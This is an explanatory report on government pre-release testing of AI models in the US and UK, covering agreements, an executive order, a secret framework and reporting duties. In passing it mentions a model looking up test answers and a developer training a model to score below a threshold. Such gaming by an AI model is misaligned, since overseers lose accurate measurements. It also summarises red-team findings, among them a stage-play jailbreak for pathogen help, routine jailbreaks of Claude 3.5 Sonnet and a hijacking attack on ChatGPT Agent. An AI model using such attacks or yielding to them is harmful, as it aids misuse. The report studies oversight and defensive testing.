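# Reporting Duties and Deadlines in Government Testing of AI Models Before Release

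## What is a government testing agreement, and who does what under one?

A government testing agreement is a document under which a company that builds AI models lets a government body examine a model, usually before the public can use it. The company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is the developer, and it decides when to release the model. The government body and any agency or contractor that works for it are the tester. In the United States and the United Kingdom, developers enter these agreements voluntarily. Most of the texts are not public, so outsiders know them mainly from announcements, news reports, and what testers and developers have written about their work.

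Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 24 March and gives the tester access on 3 March. The 21 days in between are the test window. The model has safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from giving dangerous help, and it refuses to explain how to culture a lethal virus. The tester discovers that it will explain if the question is written as dialogue for a stage play. A way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards is called a jailbreak. The tester also does elicitation, which means trying to find the most the model could do for a determined attacker, by giving the model software tools and letting it attempt each task many times.

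A finding is any result a tester could act on, such as the jailbreak, a dangerous capability like breaking into a test network unaided, or the discovery that a test was invalid because the model had looked up the answers. If the tester emails the jailbreak to the developer's security team, that is a report, which means passing a finding privately to someone able to act on it. If the tester posts the jailbreak on a website, that is disclosure. The distinction matters because the instructions that help the developer block the jailbreak also help everyone else use it.

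### The testers and where they came from

Voluntary testing by governments goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries, the European Union and the main AI companies backed joint work at the summit on testing new models before and after release, and the UK launched its AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

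Both bodies have since changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American one, which is part of NIST in the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It was later renamed again, and its NIST web page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but the agreements and most writing about them use the name CAISI.

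In November 2026, CAISI had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI relies for specialist knowledge on the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it has chaired since November 2024. The founding members came from the Defense Department and its National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

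The NSA gained a larger role in June 2026, when President Trump told several agencies in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), to design a further voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. A participating developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to trusted partners, the organisations that receive it ahead of general release. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objected that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing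 AI models remains hidden* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

### One test from start to finish

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, in which the UK's AI Security Institute looks back on its first year, gives the fullest public description of a test. The American announcements fit the same outline but give much less detail.

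A test begins with the developer telling the tester that a model is coming and roughly when. AISI designs its tests and scoring rules and drafts its results report before it gets access to the model, so that it can start at once. It also wants technical discussions with the developer's own evaluators and a look at their results. Late notice leaves less time for this preparation, so developers could have a duty to give a minimum number of days' notice.

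Then the developer gives access, often to more than the public will get. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the May 2026 announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. AISI asks for both the version meant for release and a "helpful only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse. With both, testers can assess the model's capabilities and its safeguards separately. The test window opens on the day of access, so it matters which version's delivery opens it. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model, which would give it more time, but it considers how similar the proxy must be an unsolved question.

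AISI has described testing in stages. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and write up the results. If these suggest a relevant jump in capability, the institute spends another one to two weeks on tests with more manual work, including new attack strategies and some probing by outside experts. A significant jump or a worrying result at that stage leads to full expert testing and sometimes to trials of how much the model helps real people, which can take several weeks. A model that went through all the stages in turn would need about a month at the fastest. AISI called this a work in progress, and better automation may have shortened the times since. Because the most thorough tests come last, the most serious findings will tend to arrive closest to the release date.

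Elicitation, or getting a model to show what it can do, adds a further difficulty. AISI rewords prompts, adjusts the model's settings, trains it further, breaks its safeguards and gives it software for using tools. Even so, it conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to match what a well-motivated attacker might achieve. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try hard enough. Testers can also overstate what a model can do if they tune their methods on the same tasks they later score. I expect many disputes over findings to arise because two competent teams put different amounts of effort into elicitation.

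Once staff have checked a result, the tester reports it to the developer. AISI wants the testing window to leave enough time for this before release. Rules could set a deadline for the report, counted from the day of discovery, and specify whether the tester must pass on a provisional finding or may wait until it is sure. AISI does not want to reveal its full methods to developers, and it wrote that it was still working out how to tell them about findings that might bear on national security.

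The developer now has to respond, and may retrain the model, add a filter against the jailbreak, or argue that the finding is wrong. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI's account of its work with Anthropic and OpenAI, describes a cooperative version of this process in which the companies share non-public details of their safeguards and the British and American testers help them find and repair weaknesses. An agreement could set a deadline for the developer's response and give the tester time to retest the repaired model.

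The release decision comes next. If the parties have set a deadline for settling an open finding, they also need a default rule for whether the release goes ahead or waits if the deadline passes without a decision.

Testing continues after release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and its agreements also cover released models. AISI lists reasons to retest a model, including a major update, a new tool such as web search, and a new method of getting past safeguards. People are already using the model by then, so a reporting deadline tied to the launch date doesn't work for these later tests, and they need a separate deadline.

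### Who receives a finding

The developer is the obvious recipient of test results because it can change the model. In the 2024 announcement, NIST promised Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements, and in 2026 it referred to "voluntary product improvements".

Other agencies of the tester's own government cannot repair the model, but they can prepare for it, for instance by patching hospital and bank software before attackers have the same tool. In the US, they may already know of a finding before any formal report, since evaluators from across government can join CAISI's tests and give feedback through TRAINS. Sharing information this way carries risks, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a federal store of sensitive model details would itself attract attackers. It has also become less clear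 whom CAISI itself reports to. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to place three senior CAISI officials under two White House officials, and two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had become an informal reporting line. Critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others think the center might gain standing and money.

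Test results may also go to allied governments. At Bletchley, the participating governments planned to share results with other countries where a model will be deployed, if they could do so safely. The US and UK testers have worked together since, and some developers deal with both. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* lists Microsoft among them. A developer that reports to one government may therefore, in effect, be reporting to both.

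Practice varies most in what the public is told. When the UK institute published its first results in May 2024, it identified the five models by colour instead of name, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024), so readers learned about the state of the technology but not about any particular product. It has since published a broader report on trends, which the UK government presented in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In the US, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House in June 2026 about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. His letter, released by his office as *CAISI Letter* (2026), asked that the center be free to publish where possible. By November the Associated Press was reporting that publication had stopped. NIST does list at least one CAISI assessment from June or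 later, of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. That model was already public and its maker was a foreign competitor, so the assessment is weak evidence of how CAISI would treat an unreleased American one.

### Why the developer normally decides on release

A voluntary agreement gives the tester access to a model but does not, by itself, let the tester forbid the model's release. Neither government has claimed that power for its testing body. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government wrote that the institute was not a regulator and would not designate any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. Trump's order says its testing provisions should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

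There is also a scientific reason. AISI considered the methods too immature for a tester to certify a model as safe, and a body that cannot vouch for a model is badly placed to approve one. A practical reason is that developers can decline to take part. In 2024 AISI reported "real engagement" from leading companies, but Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* cited Politico's reporting that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the agreed access to their latest models. A tester that demanded too much might see fewer models. This is an argument against strict duties in a voluntary system, but it is also the usual argument for replacing that system with law. British ministers have so far kept testing voluntary, though the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment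 Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

The word "normally" is needed because a government can also use other laws. Trump's order leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and in June 2026 the US government forced two released Anthropic models offline for 18 days. A developer that gives a tester access to its model is therefore also informing a government that may be able to act against it. The drafters of a testing agreement have to settle what the tester must report and how soon, who decides when the two sides disagree about a finding, and whether the government may act on what it learned without the developer's consent.

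## What do the published texts say about reporting?

The American and British governments have announced testing agreements with developers, but neither appears to have published one in full. Outsiders can read the announcements, an executive order, press accounts of a framework that the White House withheld, and some memoranda between governments. None of these is known to set a deadline for testers to report findings to the developer.

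That omission means more in some documents than in others. Anyone can read the whole executive order, so if it contains no reporting deadline, the order sets none. A press release that mentions no deadline is much weaker evidence, because the agreement behind it may contain one. The remedy also depends on whether the term exists, since a government could simply publish an existing term, but someone would have to negotiate and write a new one.

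### The American testing agreements

According to NIST's August 2024 announcement, the memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI covered models before and after public release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. NIST addressed giving results back to the companies in only one sentence, where it wrote that its AI Safety Institute "plans to provide feedback" on "potential safety improvements", working closely with the British institute.

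That sentence would cover the stage-play jailbreak described earlier, because the developer can block it. It fits other findings less well. A model's general skill at breaking into networks may have no fix that counts as a safety improvement, and the discovery that a test was invalid concerns the test more than the model. The sentence also sets no deadline, so feedback that arrived a month after launch would satisfy it. NIST may have kept the announcement loose and put firmer terms in the memoranda, but outsiders cannot check.

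In the May 2026 announcement, NIST described the agreements' purpose more broadly, saying that they support information-sharing, "voluntary product improvements", and a clear understanding within government of what AI can do and how the US compares with foreign competitors. Developers are therefore only one audience for the results. In this announcement, "feedback" refers to comments that evaluators from across government give through the TRAINS Taskforce, and NIST did not specify who receives them. The announcement contains no promise to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI like the one NIST had made to Anthropic and OpenAI.

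NIST also wrote that it had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, but it did not describe the changes. The 2024 announcement therefore describes the two agreements as they stood before the renegotiation, and the parties may since have kept, strengthened or dropped the promise of feedback.

The May text also says that the agreements support testing in classified environments, so a tester might reach a finding that the developer's engineers have no clearance to read. A reporting deadline would then be of little use unless the agreement also required an unclassified version or named cleared staff at the company. NIST added that it had drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to respond quickly to advances in AI. This could mean that they contain few fixed dates and that the two sides agree on a schedule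 for each model. That would suit test windows of different lengths, but it would also make it hard to show that a report was late.

The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for members of Congress, wrote in July 2026 that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. It's unclear whether its analysts had seen the memoranda. The only words they quoted about the agreements come from NIST's announcement, so they may have inferred this from the lack of any mention of transparency, as any outside reader could.

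CAISI's standing became less certain soon after the May announcement. NIST had described the center as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that CAISI was then told to take the announcement down while the White House worked on its executive order, and that the order, signed four weeks after the announcement, does not mention the center. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne, told Axios that people would ask whether the government was reducing CAISI's role or redefining it. The Commerce Department declined to answer questions about this. Developers may now face two channels, CAISI's agreements and the framework under the order. Nothing public explains whether findings from one must be shared with the people working in the other.

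### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The order is the only American document on testing before release that the public can read in full. Its third section, as printed in the Federal Register, has three parts.

Section 3(a) requires the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold for covered frontier models. The NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and other officials before deciding whether a model qualifies. The agencies share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

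That last clause is the only part of section 3 about reporting test results. The words "as appropriate" let the agencies decide whether to share an assessment, how much of it to share and when. They could tell a developer that its model had crossed the threshold without explaining which tests it had passed. The clause also mentions researchers, so it isn't limited to the developer of the tested model. It covers only assessments of cyber capability, so if a tester with access to a covered model found that it gave good instructions for making a pathogen, or that its safeguards failed against a simple jailbreak, the order would not direct the tester to tell anyone.

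Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to one that does, and help choose the trusted partners. Access can last for up to 30 days before the developer's planned release to those partners, so a developer that allowed three days would still meet the order's terms.

The period also ends when trusted partners receive the model, although press accounts, including the one by Axios, often describe it as 30 days before public release. Suppose a developer plans to release a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. It can give the government access on 1 September, 30 days before the partners and 61 days before the public. The order does not set the gap between these two releases. If a tester discovers a jailbreak on 15 October, a rule requiring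 reports "before release" could mean that the deadline has already passed or that the tester has until 1 November. A reporting deadline for covered models would have to specify which release it refers to.

The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Most of these protect the developer against leaks and theft. A broad nondisclosure requirement could also limit reporting by stopping a tester from telling another agency or an allied government about a finding. The requirement on "use" may matter most for unilateral action, because a developer could ask for a term that lets the government use its access only for testing and bars it from relying on the results to restrict the model later. The order neither includes nor rules out such a term, and leaves the details to the framework.

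The disclaimer of mandatory licensing in section 3(c) applies only to "this section" of the order. It prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority to block a release, but not from citing another law. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers, and ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models.

Section 5 also contains a clause, standard in executive orders, that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government. A developer that never received an assessment, or received it after launch, could not sue under the order. It might have a claim under its own agreement with the tester, if that agreement is a binding contract and includes a duty to report. Whether these agreements meet either condition is not publicly known.

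Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft of the executive order in May but called off the ceremony, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had reportedly warned him that federal review could slow American companies and that a voluntary framework might someday become mandatory. The draft, printed in full in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, would have let developers give the government access for up to 90 days before release to trusted partners.

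The only substantive change to section 3 between the draft and the signed order is the cut in the access period from 90 days to 30. The clause on sharing assessments "as appropriate" is identical in both. Shortening the access period without adding a reporting deadline makes late findings more likely. The British institute's full series of tests would take about a month at the fastest. Ninety days would have left time for the developer to repair the model and the tester to check the repair. With 30 days, the most thorough tests would finish at about the time the trusted partners received the model.

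### The framework of August 2026

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. The White House told Axios that officials had met the deadline, but it would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the finished version with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies taking part in the process would receive the details.

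Outsiders know about the framework's contents from reporters and their unnamed sources. In the fullest account, Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), people briefed on the meetings described a framework for closed models, meaning those whose developers don't publish the trained model for others to download. A covered model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the sources saw no clear definition of either. The framework explicitly avoids restricting open models after their release. Officials from several parts of the administration would review covered models for up to 30 days. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who had used them.

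Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported the exemption for open models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cited a source familiar with the briefing who confirmed that the two key terms lacked clear definitions. Nolan took some details from the Axios account, so the two articles are not fully independent. The exemption looks fairly well supported, but there is less evidence for the finer details of the review.

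One of those details could greatly affect how developers respond to findings. Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, without specifying whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff. Under that reading, the review would limit companies' internal use of powerful models before release, a practice that worries some safety researchers. It would also make repairs difficult, because engineers who can't run a model can't easily reproduce a jailbreak or test a new filter against it. The line might instead refer to government employees, which would fit with the access logs and the order's mention of insider risk. Without the text, both readings remain possible.

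According to both accounts, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Testing at that stage means the results apply to the product people receive, not to an early version that may behave differently. However, if testers find a serious problem, the developer has the least time to retrain the model and has already made commitments to customers. A short reporting deadline is therefore more valuable under this policy than it would be if testing started months earlier.

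None of these accounts describes a duty to report findings, a deadline for doing so or a way to settle disagreements. That's weak evidence that the framework lacks them, because sources at a briefing tend to pass on what affects their companies most, such as which models the framework covers, and reporters may not have asked about the rest. The negotiators may also have discussed timing. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), relaying a Financial Times story, said the July talks aimed to set benchmarks and timelines for advanced models. The timelines could concern reports to developers, or only the length of the review.

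More than two dozen organisations on the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable federal rules, compared the framework to a rulebook for protecting the public that only the companies could read. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears heavy regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Publishing the text would help with both criticisms, because readers could see how much the government asks of developers and what it promises them in return.

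The White House can reasonably argue that some details should stay secret. An attacker who knew exactly how the NSA measured cyber capability could learn which skills the government considers most dangerous, and a developer could train a model to score below the threshold. These reasons don't apply to terms such as the number of days in which a tester must report a finding or the title of the official who hears a developer's objection, because publishing them would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

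### The lawsuit over the text

On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked for the names of participating companies, the legal authority for the framework, and similar records about GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It sent the requests to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

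Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the federal court in Washington to order the agencies to produce the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of the month, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The group's main argument about secrecy, in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), is that the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which officials had already shown to private companies. The group's lawyers also quoted a White House official who had told Axios that the administration did not have to broadcast things "just because" they were unclassified.

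The group considered the matter urgent because models were already going through review, and rules that become public after a release can't help anyone judge that release. The filing also mentions that OpenAI agreed in June, at the government's request and without any public order, to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted. If that is typical, private requests may shape releases more than the formal terms do, and the framework's text would answer only part of the group's question.

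The two sides then reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the government had declined to hand over the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October and the accompanying index of the withheld records and the reasons for withholding each one. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and released none of them, even in part.

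The index confirms that the framework exists as a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026. That is long enough for a clause on reporting findings, but it leaves little space for a detailed procedure once the document has dealt with coverage, security, confidentiality and trusted partners. Any such procedure may be in a classified annex or in the agreements with individual companies.

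Another record is a 24 May draft of the executive order, which the government offered as the document covering the framework's legal authority. The remaining 28 are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming the trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model early. Officials were therefore approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The index lists no reports of test results, but Protect Democracy hadn't asked for any, so we can't tell from it whether developers receive them.

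The government relied on three exemptions in the Act for the framework itself. The first covers national security information, the second covers material that a separate law protects, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and the third covers internal deliberations and legal advice. The first is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because it applies to information that the government has properly classified. Perhaps officials have since classified the text, or perhaps the remark was careless. The third is also hard to reconcile, as far as it concerns internal deliberations, with a document that officials had finished and gone over with outside companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds, and news outlets do not appear to have reported any later step in the case by early December.

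### The September accord

Trump and the leaders of six technology companies did publish a different agreement while the lawsuit was going on. They signed it on 29 September 2026, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

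*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised to adopt internal controls and bring in an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says that Congress or regulators might eventually turn the steps into law.

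In December, a White House task force met the companies and set a deadline for appointing the auditors (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the deadline is 31 December, with further dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

The accord names a recipient for reports more clearly than any public text on government testing does. However, its auditors examine a company's controls and report to the company's own board, whereas CAISI and the NSA examine models on the government's behalf. The accord's dates concern setting up the audits and are not known to include a deadline for passing on a dangerous result. Still, the White House published this agreement and attached dates to it, so a voluntary arrangement with these companies doesn't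 have to be secret or open-ended.

### British and other memoranda

The British institute has written more about its methods than the American one but, as far as is publicly known, has not released a testing agreement with any developer. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote that it had tested a frontier model before deployment and would "share more in due course". In its statements of approach, discussed in the previous section, the institute says it aims to report results early enough for the developer to act before release. The agreements may contain a matching clause, or the institute may simply be describing good practice.

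Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, announced a memorandum between the institute and Google DeepMind in December 2025. They described it as one part of a broader collaboration with the UK government. Because the memorandum focuses on foundational safety and security research, the terms for testing unreleased models, including any such clause, are probably elsewhere.

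Agreements between governments are easier to find. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* contains the memorandum between the British and American institutes, which provides for sharing information across all their activities "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The memorandum therefore does not override a developer's agreement that prohibits the British institute from passing on test results. If the agreement permits sharing, a jailbreak that a tester reports in London could reach Washington the same day. A developer has to read its agreement with each tester to know where its results may go, and outsiders cannot read those agreements.

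The August 2026 framework may complicate this cooperation. In October, it was still unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). If it does, the British institute could not test covered American models before release, regardless of its agreements with the developers. When Axios asked in August whether foreign governments might count as trusted partners, the European Union declined to comment and the UK did not reply.

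Newer national institutes have also made public agreements with each other. Australia and the UK signed a memorandum in May 2026, when Australia was still setting up its AI Safety Institute. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists sharing information on emerging capabilities and risks, and on best practices for testing. The UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks* adds research findings to that list. The UK and Germany issued a joint statement on 30 June, which the AI Security Institute describes as a commitment to collaborate on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI.

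These documents govern relations between institutes, and they could matter a great deal once a tester has a finding to share. But they don't give a developer the right to be told about a flaw in its own model, and the published summaries include no deadline for telling an ally about one. A government therefore couldn't use them as a template for a reporting clause.

### The arrangements compared

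The table below covers the arrangements under which a government tester examines a model. "Absent" means the full text is public and lacks the term. "Not public" means the term may exist in an unpublished text. The August framework column relies on press reports. The 2024 memoranda column describes the memoranda as NIST announced them, before it renegotiated them.

| Term | NIST memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2024 | CAISI agreements, 2026 | Executive Order 14409, section 3 | White House framework, August 2026 | UK institute's testing agreements |
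|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access period | Before and after public release; length not public | Before and after public release; length not public | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release, according to Axios | Before release; length not public |
| Report to developer | Institute "plans to provide feedback"; any duty not public | Not public | Cyber assessments shared "as appropriate"; duty absent | Not public | Institute aims to report its results; any duty not public |
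| Deadline for the report | Not public | Not public | Absent | Not public; talks reportedly covered "timelines" | Not public; institute wants time before release |
| Publication of findings | Not public; no provision, according to the Congressional Research Service | Not public | Absent | Not public | Not public |
| Dispute procedure | Not public | Not public | Absent | Not public | Not public |
| Later action by the government | Not public | Not public | No licensing power under section 3; agencies keep their other powers | Not public, except that it reportedly does not restrict open models after release | Not public |

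## How have testers reported their findings in practice?

Because most testing agreements are secret, the best evidence about reporting comes from accounts of particular tests. Public records of a handful of tests from 2024 and 2025 are detailed enough to trace some findings from the tester to the developer. The main accounts came from testers in 2024 and from developers in 2025. In 2026 the public learned much less about government tests of American models, partly because the White House restricted what CAISI could publish.

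### The joint reports of 2024

In the earliest case, the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the American institute under the memorandum between them. Anthropic disclosed this when it launched the model, as MeriTalk later recounted, so it presumably had no objection. The American institute did not sign its own agreement with Anthropic until August, so it received results on an American company's model before it had arranged to test the company's models itself.

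That autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of the model. Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their results four weeks later, on 19 November. They had given Anthropic the findings before the release, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. NIST said only that the testers had access for "a limited period", so outsiders can't tell how long they had access or how long Anthropic had to respond.

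Most of the capability results were unremarkable. The American team set the model 40 public cybersecurity challenges, and it solved 32.5% of them, against 35% for the best comparison model, a difference of one challenge. The British team used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. At the level it called "cybersecurity apprentice", the new model solved 36% and the best comparison model 29%. The two results could both be right, since the institutes used different tasks. NIST also warned that small gaps might fall within the margin of error, so a developer would have ample grounds to dispute a finding like this.

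In biology, the American team found that the model mostly scored well below human experts on multiple-choice research questions but sometimes beat them when it could use bioinformatics software. The British institute withheld its biology results from publication. NIST wrote that Anthropic had received the findings and made no exception for biology, so the company may well have seen results that the public did not. This suggests that testers can share a sensitive result with a developer without publishing it.

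The results on safeguards were worse. The American testers tried jailbreaks that anyone could find online, and most of them worked. The British testers added their own jailbreaks and could "routinely" get past the safeguards. Anthropic had these findings before the launch and went ahead. The institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness and that developers can use protections besides the ones tested, which makes the launch less alarming. Still, NIST did not describe any fix or any discussion of delaying the release.

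The full technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) explains how the American team built the AI system that graded the model's answers, and includes the grader's instructions. Whether an answer counts as harmful is partly a matter of judgement, so a developer needs details like these to challenge a score properly.

In December 2024 the institutes published a second joint report, on OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). It covered biology, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development, but this time they left out safeguards, so the report is less useful for deciding what to fix. The institutes also specified that they had tested "a version of" o1. A finding about one version can go out of date before launch if the developer keeps training the model or changes its filters.

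### ChatGPT Agent and the one-day repair

The only published repair time in these cases comes from OpenAI. In July 2025, the company released ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's team used early access to learn how the system worked, then later attacked the released version and found two new security vulnerabilities. In certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

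CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. On further analysis, its team got around those protections by combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. According to OpenAI, CAISI reported it immediately and the company fixed the problem within one business day.

"Immediately" could mean different things here, because CAISI found the flaws before it learned that they were dangerous. OpenAI gave no dates, but suppose CAISI found the two flaws on 20 July, shortly after the launch, and the working attack on 30 July. A deadline running from 20 July would have made CAISI report something it considered harmless, while one running from 30 July would have left OpenAI unaware for ten days of flaws in a product that people were already using. I think the earlier report would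 have been better, since OpenAI knew its own protections in more detail than CAISI did and might have seen the danger sooner. The drawback is that testers would send developers more reports that turn out not to matter.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the one-day figure. The two flaws were traditional software vulnerabilities, which engineers can often correct by changing a few lines of code. A jailbreak can be much harder to fix, because the developer may have to retrain a filter and then check that it still lets harmless questions through. One business day can also run from Friday to Monday. OpenAI did not mention a retest by CAISI, so the claim that the repair worked is the company's own. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published 13 days later, credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" but referred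 readers to the companies' posts for the details.

CAISI found this attack after launch, even though it had access beforehand. A testing agreement that required reports only during the test window would not have required CAISI to report it.

### Three months of testing on OpenAI's biological safeguards

The British institute worked with OpenAI differently, in what OpenAI described as an ongoing collaboration not tied to any one launch. From May 2025, the institute's testers looked for ways past the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping people misuse biology, and they continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

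The testers had far more access than customers have. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. They could read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for dangerous conversations, and OpenAI turned off some protections so the testers could examine others separately. The two teams met about once a week. The testers would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testers would attack it again.

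The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in this period, or roughly one a week. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its policies, and others to train its filters further. OpenAI did not specify how many of the reports it acted on, how long any repair took, or whether any weakness remained unfixed when GPT-5 launched. It said that it "triaged" the reports, meaning that it assessed and prioritized them, but a company can triage a report and decide not to act on it.

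OpenAI also passed on the institute's overall opinion that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests, took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but in ordinary use it would probably have noticed the warnings and banned the account.

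This could plausibly lead to disputes. A tester can truthfully report that it found a universal jailbreak, and the developer can truthfully reply that a real attacker would have lost their account long before finding it. They would agree on what happened in the test but not on how much it matters. In this case, any disagreement stayed private, and the public has only OpenAI's summary of the institute's opinion.

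Weekly meetings probably made a formal reporting deadline unnecessary, because testers could tell the developer's engineers about a finding within days. But the arrangement depended on goodwill on both sides and on a company willing to prepare special versions of its systems. A deadline would matter more with a less cooperative developer, or if testing left time for only one or two meetings.

### Anthropic's classifiers

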